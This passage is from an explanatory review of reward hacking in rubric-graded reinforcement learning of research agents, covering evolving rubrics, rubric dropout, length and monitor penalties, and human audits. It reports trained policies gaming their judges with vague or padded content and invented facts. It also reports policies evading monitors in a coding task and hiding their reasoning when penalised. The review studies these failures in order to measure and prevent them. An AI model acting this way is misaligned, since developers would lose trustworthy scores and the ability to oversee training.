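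The best combination scored higher than the best single judge, which scored 0.339. But GPT-4o-mini was both one of the combination's training judges and the grader, so some of the gain could come from learning that judge's preferences. On multiple-choice science questions with known answers, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference of less than one question in a hundred. The study offers some evidence that a panel can improve results, but it doesn't measure whether exploitation fell.

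### Can judges find faults in a research agent's work?

*Time to REFLECT* tests judges on research agents' work. The researchers took search sessions and reports from agents, including DR Tulu, and had a language model insert one small fault into each and leave the rest unchanged. Two annotators checked that the fault was present in the altered version and absent from the original. The main test had 140 faults in reasoning, 132 in tool use and 200 in reports.

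Each of 14 judges graded the original and the altered version separately. A judge succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. These are the success rates of six judges, in per cent:

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
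| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 3.8 | 14.5 |

The highest figure in each column is also the best result among all 14 judges. Ties count as failures, so chance isn't 50%, and a judge that always gave both versions the same score would get 0%. The success rates don't separate ties from cases where the faulty report scored higher. In GRPO training, a tie gives no signal in favor of the sound report, but a higher score for the faulty report reinforces the fault.

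Judges did better when they graded individual steps or passages instead of the whole session or report. On reports, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 38.0% to 55.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. But grading every passage of every report during training would cost more, and some faults, such as drifting off topic, were easier to find in the whole text. The test is from May 2026, so newer judges may do better.

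A judge that misses most small faults can still help train an agent. Shao and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 steps of DR Tulu's reinforcement learning with Qwen3-8B, the lowest-scoring judge in the table above on reports. It replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-4.1 as the rubric writer. Qwen3-8B was also the model from which they had built DR Tulu. The benchmarks kept their usual judges:

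| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-8B judge | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions (SQAv2) | 72.3 | 85.3 | 85.8 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 39.7 | 42.2 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 69.2 | 70.2 |
| DeepResearchBench | 39.0 | 39.1 | 40.1 |

Shao and colleagues report average gains of 4.4 points with Qwen3-8B as the judge and 5.7 with the GPT models. The scores in the table give slightly smaller gains, about 3.9 and 5.1, because the starting scores average 54.5 rather than the reported 53.9. By either calculation, the gain with the weaker judge was about three-quarters of the gain with the GPT models.

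Most of the improvement came from the scientific questions, where the score includes citation quality. On DeepResearchBench, the agent trained with Qwen3-8B hardly improved. The comparison changed the rubrics as well as the judge, because Qwen3-8B wrote them after seeing only the agents' final answers instead of their full search sessions.

These gains don't rule out exploitation, since real improvement and false credits also occurred together in the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues.

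## Do penalties and changing rubrics prevent exploitation?

Developers can also keep the same judge but add criteria during training, hide some criteria at random, or subtract points for known tricks. Several of these changes have reduced exploitation, but it often continued at a lower level or took another form. Nearly all direct measurements of their effect on exploitation come from models that answer without searching. Shao and colleagues developed one of the methods for a research agent, but tested it mainly through benchmark scores.

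### Adding criteria during training

Nobody who writes a rubric in advance can foresee every fault a policy will develop. Shao and colleagues therefore let DR Tulu's rubrics change as the agent changed, which they call evolving rubrics. The procedure for each question goes as follows:

1. **Search:** Before training, software searches for the question, and a language model writes initial criteria from the results. These stay in the rubric throughout training. (About 4,000 of the roughly 9,000 training questions came from a dataset that already had rubrics, so Shao and colleagues started with those.)
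2. **Compare:** At each training step, the agent writes several reports on the question. A language model reads the reports, the searches behind them and the current rubric, then proposes up to five new criteria.
3. **Add:** A positive criterion credits a strength or a relevant finding that the rubric doesn't yet cover. A negative criterion takes points away for a fault, such as confusing correlation with causation.
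4. **Grade:** The training judge grades every report on the initial and added criteria, and GRPO updates the agent.
5. **Prune:** The software deletes any added criterion on which all the reports got the same mark. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps the highest, up to a fixed number.

Suppose several reports on congestion charges list studies but not their findings. The model could add a negative criterion for this fault, with a weight of −2. The score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive weights, which is 10 in the earlier rubric. A report that earned 6 points on the positive criteria would drop from 0.6 to 0.4 if it had the fault, and reports without it would keep their scores.

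Pruning suits GRPO because a criterion that gives every report the same mark doesn't affect the differences between their scores. But pruning also limits what negative criteria can do. If all the reports share a fault, the software deletes the criterion against it. The software also deletes the criterion once the agent has learned to avoid the fault, which could then return until the model detects it again. Shao and colleagues don't report how often either happened.

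New criteria don't make the judge grade more carefully either, so a vague sentence that could earn credit under the old criteria may still earn it under the new ones.

### What DR Tulu's tests measured

Shao and colleagues compared fixed rubrics. Some were written from memory, some were written after a search, and one was a general rubric, a single grading prompt for all questions. All the training questions were about scientific literature.

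| Rubric used in training | Scientific questions | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Written from memory | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Written after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The average scores hide differences between kinds of question. All three kinds of rubric raised the score on scientific questions by 7 to 10 points, but the general and memory-based rubrics lowered it on everything else. The search-based rubrics mostly avoided those losses. This pattern could come from an agent exploiting its judge, or from one simply specialising in the kind of question it trained on.

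In a separate comparison that ran for 2,500 steps, Shao and colleagues trained one agent with search-based rubrics alone and another with evolving criteria added. The evolving criteria raised the average score across three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. It may have widened because the evolving criteria prevented exploitation late in training. A simpler explanation is that these criteria contained findings from the agent's searches, so they taught it to cover more.

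Benchmark scores measure how good the finished reports are, not how much of the training score was false. To measure that, researchers could have the training judge and a reference judge grade saved reports from both runs on one shared rubric, then compare how much the training judge over-credited each run's reports.

The only direct evidence about an unwanted behaviour comes from a small demonstration by Shao and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on one request, to write a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (a technique in which a model looks up documents before answering). The model had no search tool. The rubric started with one criterion, that the survey mention the first paper to propose the technique.

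Some of the answers contained Python code. One was a program for analysing survey data, followed by an assurance that the code "creates a survey". In the run with evolving rubrics, the model that wrote new criteria detected the code and added criteria that penalised it, and code became less common. The run with the fixed rubric had nothing to discourage code.

This shows that the mechanism can work on a fault nobody had predicted. But it is weak evidence about exploitation. Stray code is a known quirk of Qwen models, and it probably earned no credit under a criterion about citing a paper. The evolving rubric removed a fault that the original rubric did not cover, which is easier than removing one that the judge rewards.

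### Hiding criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tested rubric dropout, a change that requires much less computation, and measured exploitation directly. At each training step, the software leaves a new random share of the rubric's criteria out of the reward, always keeping at least three. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra computation.

All the answers in a GRPO group share the same mask, which is the choice of criteria to leave out. If each answer had its own mask, one might be scored without an easy criterion and another without a hard one, so their scores would not be comparable.

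In the earlier congestion-charge example, the judge wrongly credited report D for explaining where traffic went. The rubric has four criteria, so dropout can remove only one at a time. When it removes the traffic criterion, 7 points remain, and the reports score 4/7, 5/7, 6/7 and 6/7. The advantages are then −1.51, −0.30, +0.90 and +0.90, the same as if the judge had graded D correctly. But dropout removes that criterion in only a quarter of the steps. In the others, it removes a harmless criterion and D keeps its false credit.

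Averaged over many masks, dropout doesn't favour honest reports over exploitative ones. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a dropout rate of f shrinks every report's average lead over its group by the same factor, 1 − f. What changes is how much that lead varies from step to step. If c₁ to cₖ are the points by which each criterion puts a report ahead of or behind its group's average, then

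variance of the lead = f(1 − f)(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₖ²)

Suppose two reports each lead by 3 points, one through a single criterion and the other through 1 point on each of three criteria. At a dropout rate of 50%, the variance of the lead is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 for the first report and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from reports that are better in several ways. However, a lead that comes from one hard-won finding is as noisy as a lead that comes from one trick. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have shown that it is why dropout works.

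The results come from the medical and science runs described earlier, in which the reference judge's score rose and then fell. This table gives that score late in training, averaged over steps 400 to 600, in per cent:

| Policy | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
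| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout at 50% raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's late score by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The gain in medicine could easily be chance, because repeating a run can shift the score by more than 2.0 points. Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with 50% dropout, and it scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The 8-billion-parameter policy's gains in science are much larger, and they appeared at both dropout rates.

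Even in science, dropout slowed the decline in the reference score but didn't stop it. With 50% dropout, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. At that step, the training judge credited about 88% of the criteria with dropout and 90% without it. The share that was over-credited was 34.7% with dropout and 43.4% without it. The gap between the runs remained after two full passes through the training questions, so dropout did more than delay the same collapse by a few hundred steps.

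The answers improved most on content that takes work to write. The reference judge passed 55.9% of the science criteria that asked for a comparison, up from 41.9%, and 64.8% of those that asked for limitations, up from 52.4%. The pass rate for criteria that asked for an example rose by only about 4 points. The policy trained with dropout also kept its wording more varied, while the one trained without it settled into templates.

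Dropout did little to raise the policy's peak score. At 8 billion parameters, the peak reference score in medicine was 31.5 with 50% dropout and 31.2 without it. In science, it was 69.8 with dropout and 67.5 without. A developer who can afford a reference judge could therefore get most of the benefit without dropout by stopping training near the peak. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed.

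The dropout rate made little difference in medicine. With rates from 20% to 50%, late scores matched or slightly exceeded those of the run without dropout. Scores were slightly lower at 60%, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left to represent a good answer. Dropout cannot help with anything the rubric omits, whatever the rate.

### Criteria that repeat each other

Dropping criteria separately works badly when a rubric asks for the same thing twice. One medical rubric in the training data concerned nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children. One criterion asked for an explanation that mentions loose ligaments, and another required the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If dropout removes the first criterion, the phrase can still earn credit under the second. A third criterion required two names for the injury to appear at least twice each. Criteria like the second and third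 reward set phrases and repetition even when the judge applies them perfectly.

If dropout removes each criterion independently 50% of the time, two duplicate criteria both disappear 25% of the time, and three all disappear 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and removes or keeps each group as a unit, so the duplicates all disappear together 50% of the time.

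For the largest policy, block dropout produced a late reference score 1.5 points higher in science and 0.8 points higher in medicine than ordinary dropout at the same rate. Yang and colleagues report gains for the smaller policies too, including 2.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. Each method was run twice for that policy, and the 2.8-point gain comes from the later pair of runs. In the earlier pair, block dropout scored 25.1 and ordinary dropout 26.2. Averaged over both runs, the two methods differ by less than a point. The science gains are more consistent, between 1.5 and 2.2 points at all three sizes, but each comes from a single pair of runs.

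### Giving more weight to criteria that divide the group

A method called POW3R concentrates the reward on certain criteria instead of spreading it over more of them, as dropout does. It raises the weight of criteria that some answers in a group meet and others don't, and lowers the weight of criteria on which all the answers get the same verdict. This is sensible because the policy can learn only from differences within a group.

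In Yang and colleagues' medical test, this did worse than ordinary training. The late reference score was 27.0 versus 28.2, and the share of over-credited criteria was 42.2% versus 40.4%. The peak scores were almost identical, so the harm came from a steeper decline afterwards.

POW3R appears to put the most pressure on the criteria the policy is just learning to exploit. If a share s of the answers meets a criterion, the variance of the verdicts is s(1 − s). The variance is 0.06 when a trick appears in 1 answer out of 16, peaks at 0.25 when it appears in 8, and returns to 0.06 at 15, so the extra weight arrives while the trick is spreading. A real skill produces the same curve as it spreads, so the variance can't be used to distinguish the two.

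The evidence against POW3R comes from one run of a modified version. Yang and colleagues' rubrics had no category labels, so they couldn't balance the weights within categories as the original method does, and they left out its smoothing over time. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), however, reports that POW3R beat plain GRPO by about a point on average. Another weighting scheme, which estimates the difficulty of each criterion from its text, beat POW3R by 0.8 points. Its median answers were also shorter than plain GRPO's in all 12 combinations of dataset and policy. But these gains are in rubric scores after training, which a policy can raise by exploiting the rubric.

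DR Tulu's pruning also favours criteria whose scores vary within the group, so it might share this weakness. DR Tulu still improved on its benchmarks, but no experiment has compared its pruning rule with, say, keeping criteria at random.

### Penalties for length

Longer answers have more chances to earn false credit, but they can also contain more legitimate content, so a length penalty can discourage both. When the medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study nearly tripled in length, the answers met more of the rubric, and much of the added text was material the rubric had asked for.

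*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes early experiments in which a model trained on open-ended tasks learned to exploit the model judge scoring its answers. The developers responded with two penalties. One lowers the reward if the answer gets longer without a matching increase in the reasoning before it. The other starts when the answer passes a set length, increases from there, and stays at −1 beyond a second limit. This kind of penalty can cap an answer's length, but below the cap it doesn't distinguish a template from a paragraph of evidence.

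How the penalty combines with the rest of the reward makes a difference. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares two forms:

added: reward = task score + λ × length term

multiplied: reward = task score × length term

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the length term is higher for shorter outputs. Adding the terms rewards even an empty report for being short, whereas multiplying them gives no reward for brevity when the content scores zero. In training, adding the terms lowered the task score at every strength tested, but the score kept rising when they were multiplied. To keep length from outweighing quality in their long-form writer, Wu and colleagues put the length, format and quality rewards on a common scale before averaging them.

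A penalty can also apply to the wrong text. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) penalised long reasoning to prevent possible exploitation of a rubric reward, starting at 8,000 tokens and removing the whole reward at 16,000. Reinforcement learning without the penalty raised the model's benchmark score from 22.8 to 24.6, but with the penalty the score fell to 20.9. The reasoning became much shorter, but the tasks apparently needed the longer reasoning. A research agent could also perform worse if a length penalty counted its searches and notes along with the report.

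None of these experiments tested whether a length penalty reduced over-crediting. Under such a penalty, a policy could write a shorter list of vague sentences, and the judge could still over-credit each one.

### Penalties for known tricks

A narrower penalty targets one behaviour, like the criterion against self-praise that He and colleagues added to every rubric. When they left out both this criterion and another against unfinished answers, self-praise and overlong answers appeared. They only inspected examples, so they could have missed subtler persuasion even with the criteria in place.

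Their all-or-nothing reward made these criteria unusually powerful, because a single boast could lose the model the entire reward. In a rubric of 30 equally weighted criteria, where the score is the share met, the same boast would lower the score by about 3 points out of 100. If the boast won false credit on two other criteria, it would still raise the score overall. Huang and colleagues' filter against flattery avoids this problem by setting the whole score to zero.

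An all-or-nothing reward also suited He and colleagues' task because the benchmark counted only complete success. With this reward, the trained model met every criterion on 58.1% of the benchmark's prompts, compared with 53.6% when they rewarded the share of criteria met. But a research report graded on 30 detailed criteria would almost never meet them all, so nearly every report would get 0 and GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from.

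Developers can also have a separate model, called a monitor, look for exploitation and subtract points when it finds any. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on a task that resembles part of a research agent's work. Qwen3-4B wrote one-paragraph biographies of historical figures without searching, and was rewarded for the number of facts, the share that were true, and overall quality. It learned to include many more facts and let their accuracy fall, because the added reward for detail exceeded the reward lost for inaccuracy.

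Whether a penalty deters this depends on how often the monitor catches it. Exploitation stops paying when

penalty × (share of exploits flagged − share of honest answers flagged) > gain from exploiting

Suppose invented details raise a biography's score by 0.2, and a monitor subtracts 0.5 from each answer it flags. If it flags 30% of the answers with invented details and 5% of the honest ones, inventing details increases the average penalty by 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.125. This is less than the 0.2 gain, so inventing details still raises the average score. If the monitor flags 70% and 15%, the increase is 0.275, and honest answers score higher on average even though three times as many of them are wrongly flagged.

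Wong and colleagues' results follow this logic. Their first monitor, a large language model that flagged an answer only when it was fairly sure, didn't reduce how often the policy invented facts. They then lowered the threshold for flagging, switched to a more capable judge and used easier prompts. Exploitation fell almost to zero, 86.2 percentage points below the rate in unmonitored training. When they undid the changes one at a time, the lower threshold and the better judge proved essential. A monitor that read the policy's internal activations instead of its text caught 68% of exploits in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged in the biographies. An improved version reduced exploitation by only 9 points.

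This is the clearest case of a penalty that stopped an exploit. Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and checked the result using a reliable way to tell true facts from false ones. In a separate coding task, policies often learned to evade the monitor instead of giving up the exploit. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring can't replace careful design of the task and its reward. For the biographies, a simpler fix might have been to subtract more reward for each false fact than a true one adds.

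Other penalties have changed the form a behaviour takes without removing the incentive for it. When Pham and colleagues penalised copying, their model refused questions instead of copying its sources. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), cited by Wong and colleagues, found that penalising exploitation detected in a model's written reasoning can fail to stop it and can make the reasoning less open. A developer who counted only copied sentences or openly discussed exploits could have mistaken either penalty for a success.

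### Writing better rubrics before training

Researchers can try to start training with a rubric that is harder to satisfy without doing the work, instead of correcting one during training. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* describes training a model to write such rubrics. The researchers collected 5,651 pairs of reports, with both reports in a pair answering the same research question. Three experts with at least a master's degree chose the better report in each pair by majority vote. The researchers then trained the rubric writer with GRPO. The reward was +1 if a judge using the rubric scored the experts' choice higher and −1 if not, plus a smaller reward for rubrics that another model rated as sound.

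On pairs it had not seen, the trained writer's rubrics picked the experts' choice 65.7% of the time. Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote did so 60.8% of the time, and one fixed set of general criteria 48.8%, about the same as a coin toss. The pairs were hard, because the researchers had removed weak reports beforehand. Two experts agreed with each other on only 71.4% of them. (The researchers treat that figure as a practical ceiling, but a rubric could in principle exceed it, because the majority of three experts is more predictable than any one of them.)

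The researchers then used the rubrics to train research agents that search. Tongyi DeepResearch's score on a benchmark of research reports rose from 41.8 to 49.3 when it was trained with the trained writer's rubrics, but only to 43.4 with GPT-5's. They didn't compare the training judge with a reference judge during the run, so it is unknown how much of the training score was false. If a rubric ranks a third of ordinary pairs wrongly, an agent could learn to exploit whatever those errors have in common. Model judges also graded the benchmark, and they may share some of the training judge's biases.

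*DEEPRUBRIC* takes its criteria from evidence instead of preferences. A language model starts with a broad topic, splits it into narrower questions over up to three levels, and keeps only the questions that retrieved documents can answer. The questions it doesn't split further become the criteria, and the model writes the research question last, to match these criteria. Rubrics have seven criteria on average, and 58% of all criteria require facts from particular documents. This makes it harder for a report to earn credit just by mentioning a topic.

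To test whether the rubrics catch false claims, the researchers took 750 reports by their trained agent, replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors, and had a judge score both versions. The judge failed to score the original higher in 6.1% of cases with the evidence-based rubrics, and in 13.2% with rubrics that a model wrote from the question and some search results. The comparison may favour the evidence-based rubrics somewhat, because the agent had trained on rubrics of that kind and its reports probably contained more of the facts they check. The test also covers only altered facts. A report could keep every checked fact correct and still pad its citations or add invented claims that no criterion covers.

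The fixed evidence-based rubrics worked about as well as DR Tulu's evolving ones as a training reward. The agent trained with them averaged 68.3 over three benchmarks after 750 hours of processor time, while a version of DR Tulu averaged 68.2 after 9,700 hours. DR Tulu's final version, which trained for longer, averages 69.8 on the same benchmarks. So rubrics don't have to change during training to produce a strong research agent.

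Searching before writing a rubric doesn't always help. When the researchers kept the training questions the same and changed only the rubrics, those written after a search gave an average score of 63.3, compared with 64.8 for those written from memory. Shao and colleagues had found the opposite. The evidence-based rubrics reached 67.1, which suggests that how the criteria relate to the question matters more than whether the writer has seen search results.

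In the paper, training for more than about one pass through the 9,000 questions brought no further gain and sometimes made the agent worse. When the researchers doubled the number of questions, the agent improved again, to 69.4. They don't connect this pattern to exploitation, but it could mean that the agent had begun to exploit fixed rubrics, or that it had memorised its training questions.

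## What have human checks outside the training loop shown?

Most evidence about exploitation comes from reference judges, which are also models and may share the training judge's weaknesses. A held-out human audit avoids this problem by having people who had no part in shaping the reward compare outputs from before and after training, without knowing which is which.

Other human checks measure different things. Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels shows how well the judge grades those particular texts, not whether training improved a policy. Experts write the questions or criteria for some benchmarks, but a model usually grades the answers. When human preferences shape the rubrics, as in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, the people who gave those preferences are part of the training loop.

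### Experts compare research plans

The most thorough audit tested a model that writes research plans without searching. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 6,872 research goals from published machine-learning papers. For each goal, one model wrote criteria based on the paper and another picked the best ten. The training judge was a frozen copy of the original Qwen3 model. It credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost. Plans had grown much longer in early experiments, so the researchers penalised any plan over 750 words.

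Twenty-five experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 new goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, with 45 minutes per comparison. The plans were identified only as A and B in their instructions. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's.

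They also compared the plans on five specific qualities:

| Quality | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Free of unnecessary steps and complexity | 36.4% |

By human standards, then, training on a model judge's scores made the plans better overall but more complicated.

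The individual verdicts were noisy. All three experts agreed on only 33 goals, and on 31 of those they preferred the trained model's plan. If each expert had chosen the trained model's plan with a 70% probability, whatever the goal, about 37 verdicts would have been unanimous. Tied scores may have lowered the count, but the experts don't seem to have agreed much about which plans were better, so the 70% is more reliable as an average than as a guide to any one plan.

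The experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. That supports the criteria the models wrote but doesn't show what the rubrics left out. The experts also graded the plans against the criteria and passed 73.8% for the untrained model and 79.8% for the trained one, a gain of 6 points. On a larger set of goals, three frontier models graded much more strictly, passing between 18% and 36% before training, but the gains from training were similar, at 5 to 7 points.

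### What the audit could and couldn't detect

Goel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as a reference judge during training. After about step 120, its score began to diverge from the training judge's, which kept rising. Later plans contained more superfluous details, which may have led the training judge to overrate them. Partly because of this analysis, the researchers chose the model from step 100 for the expert audit. That was before the overall scores diverged, so we don't know whether the experts would have liked the later plans.

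The audit confirmed one mistake by the training judge. As training went on, this judge rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less efficient. The experts also thought the trained model's plans had more unnecessary complexity. The grading guidelines already covered efficiency, so the judge had misapplied them.

Claude Sonnet 4 was a poor substitute for the experts in other respects. Choosing between plans under instructions similar to the experts', it agreed with the expert majority only 50.0% of the time, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5 and 73.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the higher figures overstate how well the models judged the plans, because a judge that always chose the trained model's plan would often agree with the experts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.44 for GPT-5, 0.27 for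 Gemini and 0.08 for Claude.

The researchers could afford the human study only for machine learning. They also trained a model on medical research goals, but the judges disagreed about its plans. Gemini preferred the trained model's plans 69.1% of the time, and Claude only 28.5%. Without experts, it is hard to tell which judge was more accurate.

### Has anyone audited a research agent this way?

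There appears to be no published study in which experts blindly compared a research agent's reports from before and after training on a judge's scores.

The closest evidence comes from *DEEPRUBRIC*, which compared its trained agent with DR Tulu. Three evaluators with research experience rated each of 30 pairs of reports without knowing which agent wrote which. By majority vote, they preferred the DEEPRUBRIC agent on all three qualities, most clearly on factual support. But both agents had trained on model judges' scores, so the comparison can't show whether that training improved either one. With only 30 pairs, the share of wins also has a margin of error of up to about ±18 percentage points.

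*Deep Research Comparator* (2025) describes a platform where people also compared finished research agents. They voted for one of two reports and could rate individual search steps and passages, giving 1,281 step ratings and 593 passage ratings. Such ratings could help locate a fault, but these compared different systems rather than one agent before and after training. The blind annotators in Pham and colleagues' copying study did compare sentences from before and after training, but the model in that study answered from supplied passages and didn't search.

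### How closely do judges match people?

Studies of judges often measure agreement with people by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for passes and one for fails. It exposes judges that pass nearly everything. If people pass 80 of 100 criteria and a judge passes all 100, the judge agrees with them 80% of the time. But its F1 is 0.89 for passes and 0 for fails, so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for research reports. People with strong science or technical backgrounds wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks, without using a model to draft them. Nine expert annotators then provided reference verdicts on 303 reports by OpenAI's, Google's and Perplexity's research agents. Three frontier model judges had a macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 against the annotators' verdicts when they could only pass or fail a criterion,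 and 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also mark it as partly met.

Some of that fall comes from adding a third grade, because random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common grades and 0.33 with three. But the remaining disagreement matters for agents like DR Tulu, whose training judge can give half marks.

The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding short examples to the criteria raised macro-F1 by 1 to 3 points out of 100, while having a model expand the criteria lowered it by about 20. This is worrying because models write most training rubrics, although expanding a person's criterion isn't the same as writing a new one. *DEER* compared five judges with domain experts, who gave two ratings to each of 45 reports. Splitting the rubric into many small items also lowered the judges' correlation with the experts, but adding expert guidance for each task raised it to its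 highest level.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, their strong training judge, agreed with experts about as well as their reference panel did on medical and science answers written without search. Its macro-F1 was just over 80 out of 100 in both subjects, compared with 79.4 to 81.3 for the panel members. GPT-4o-mini scored only 4 to 6 points lower than GPT-OSS-120B, but it gave about seven times as many false credits during training. Agreement with experts therefore ranked the two judges correctly but gave little indication of how much their performance in training would differ.

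### Why agreement can fall after training

How often a judge agrees with people depends on how often the texts contain what it misgrades. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 90% of vague sentences that mention a criterion's topic but lack the required content, and makes no other mistakes. If ordinary reports have such sentences for 30 of 1,000 criteria, the judge makes 27 mistakes and agrees with people 97.3% of the time. If training then rewards these sentences until they appear for 300 of the 1,000 criteria, the same judge makes 270 mistakes and agreement falls to 73%.

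The same limit applies to Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison with experts. The comparison used ordinary answers, and its questions and rubrics differed from those in their training runs.

In the research-plan audit, experts graded plans from the untrained and trained models against the same criteria, which allows a small before-and-after test. The majority verdict of the three frontier judges matched the experts' on 46.1% of criteria for the untrained model and 45.0% for the trained one. Agreement barely changed between the two models, and it was low mainly because the judges rejected many criteria that the experts passed. However, none of these judges had supplied the reward, and the trained model was from a point before the overall scores diverged. A stricter test would compare the training judge with experts on outputs from late in training.

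### What did people do in DR Tulu's genetics test?

Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, such as how a variant damages a protein's function. Medical professionals and geneticists had assessed 24 variants for an earlier paper on gene therapy, and two of these experts had agreed on each answer. Shao and colleagues, not the experts, turned these assessments into questions and answers for the test. GPT-4.1 graded all the reports.

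It graded them on four measures:

- **Final answer:** the share of the experts' key facts that the report includes.
- **Evidence support:** the share of cited statements that their sources support.
- **Evidence quality:** whether the cited statements include the type of evidence the question asked for.
- **Evidence synthesis:** whether at least one statement relates several sources to one another.

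The final-answer score is probably the hardest to exploit, because GPT-4.1 only had to look for facts that experts had already established. A report can satisfy the synthesis measure with one sentence. The published example of a report that met that measure is the migraine-variant report, which looks padded with citations.

With the same search tools, DR Tulu did much better on all four measures than Qwen3-8B, the model it started from. Systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini included more of the experts' facts than DR Tulu did. The comparison with Qwen3-8B can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because DR Tulu had also been fine-tuned on example research sessions. GPT-4.1 is also closely related to the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and had written criteria during training. In an audit, geneticists would compare reports from just before and just after reinforcement learning.

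### What human checkers miss

Checking long reports takes a lot of time. In the research-plan audit, experts had 45 minutes to compare two plans of at most 750 words each, with no citations to check. DR Tulu's reports average 35.8 citations each on one benchmark. At three minutes per citation, checking two such reports would take about three and a half hours. Repeating the audit's design with these reports, using three experts for each of 100 pairs, would take more than 1,000 hours of expert time.

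Experts also make mistakes when they do check, and *DeepFact* (2026) concludes that their unassisted verification is unreliable. In its test, specialists with PhD-level expertise verified claims from research agents' reports. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the others, making up a quarter of the total. They made the false ones by inserting errors into real sentences. The true ones were narrow claims with citations, which a model and then a person had checked. Four of every five hidden claims were false, so an expert who accepted every claim would have got only 20% of the hidden ones right.

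Human readers can also favour an answer because it appears well supported. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users comparing answers from models that search preferred those with more citations. Irrelevant citations helped almost as much (estimated effect 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29), while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a different pattern in people's preferences among answers to research questions. People preferred answers that cited a wider range of sources but had fewer citations in total, and they penalised answers whose inline citations didn't match the reference list. A reader can spot that mismatch without opening a source, but often has to read a source to notice that it's irrelevant. That may explain part of the difference between the studies, though the people and tasks also differed.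 Length also had a large effect, with longer answers more likely to win. These results concern citations and length, so they only indirectly support the idea that fluent writing sways readers.

Human annotators may use language models to do their checks. Goel and colleagues caught one doing so in a pilot of their study. They then hid instructions in white text in the annotation guidelines, including one to use the phrase "light-weight to create". If an annotator pasted the guidelines into a model, the phrase might appear in its output and reveal that a model had been used. The researchers also had the annotation service enforce a ban on using models.

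An audit can correct for some human error by including claims with known answers, as *DeepFact* did:

estimated error rate = (share of claims flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose checkers catch 60% of the planted errors and wrongly flag 10% of the planted true claims. If they flag 20% of an agent's claims before training and 25% after, the estimated error rates are 20% and 30%. The estimated increase is 10 percentage points, twice the increase in flagged claims. These estimates are reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the agent's own, and training may change how hard the agent's errors are to notice.
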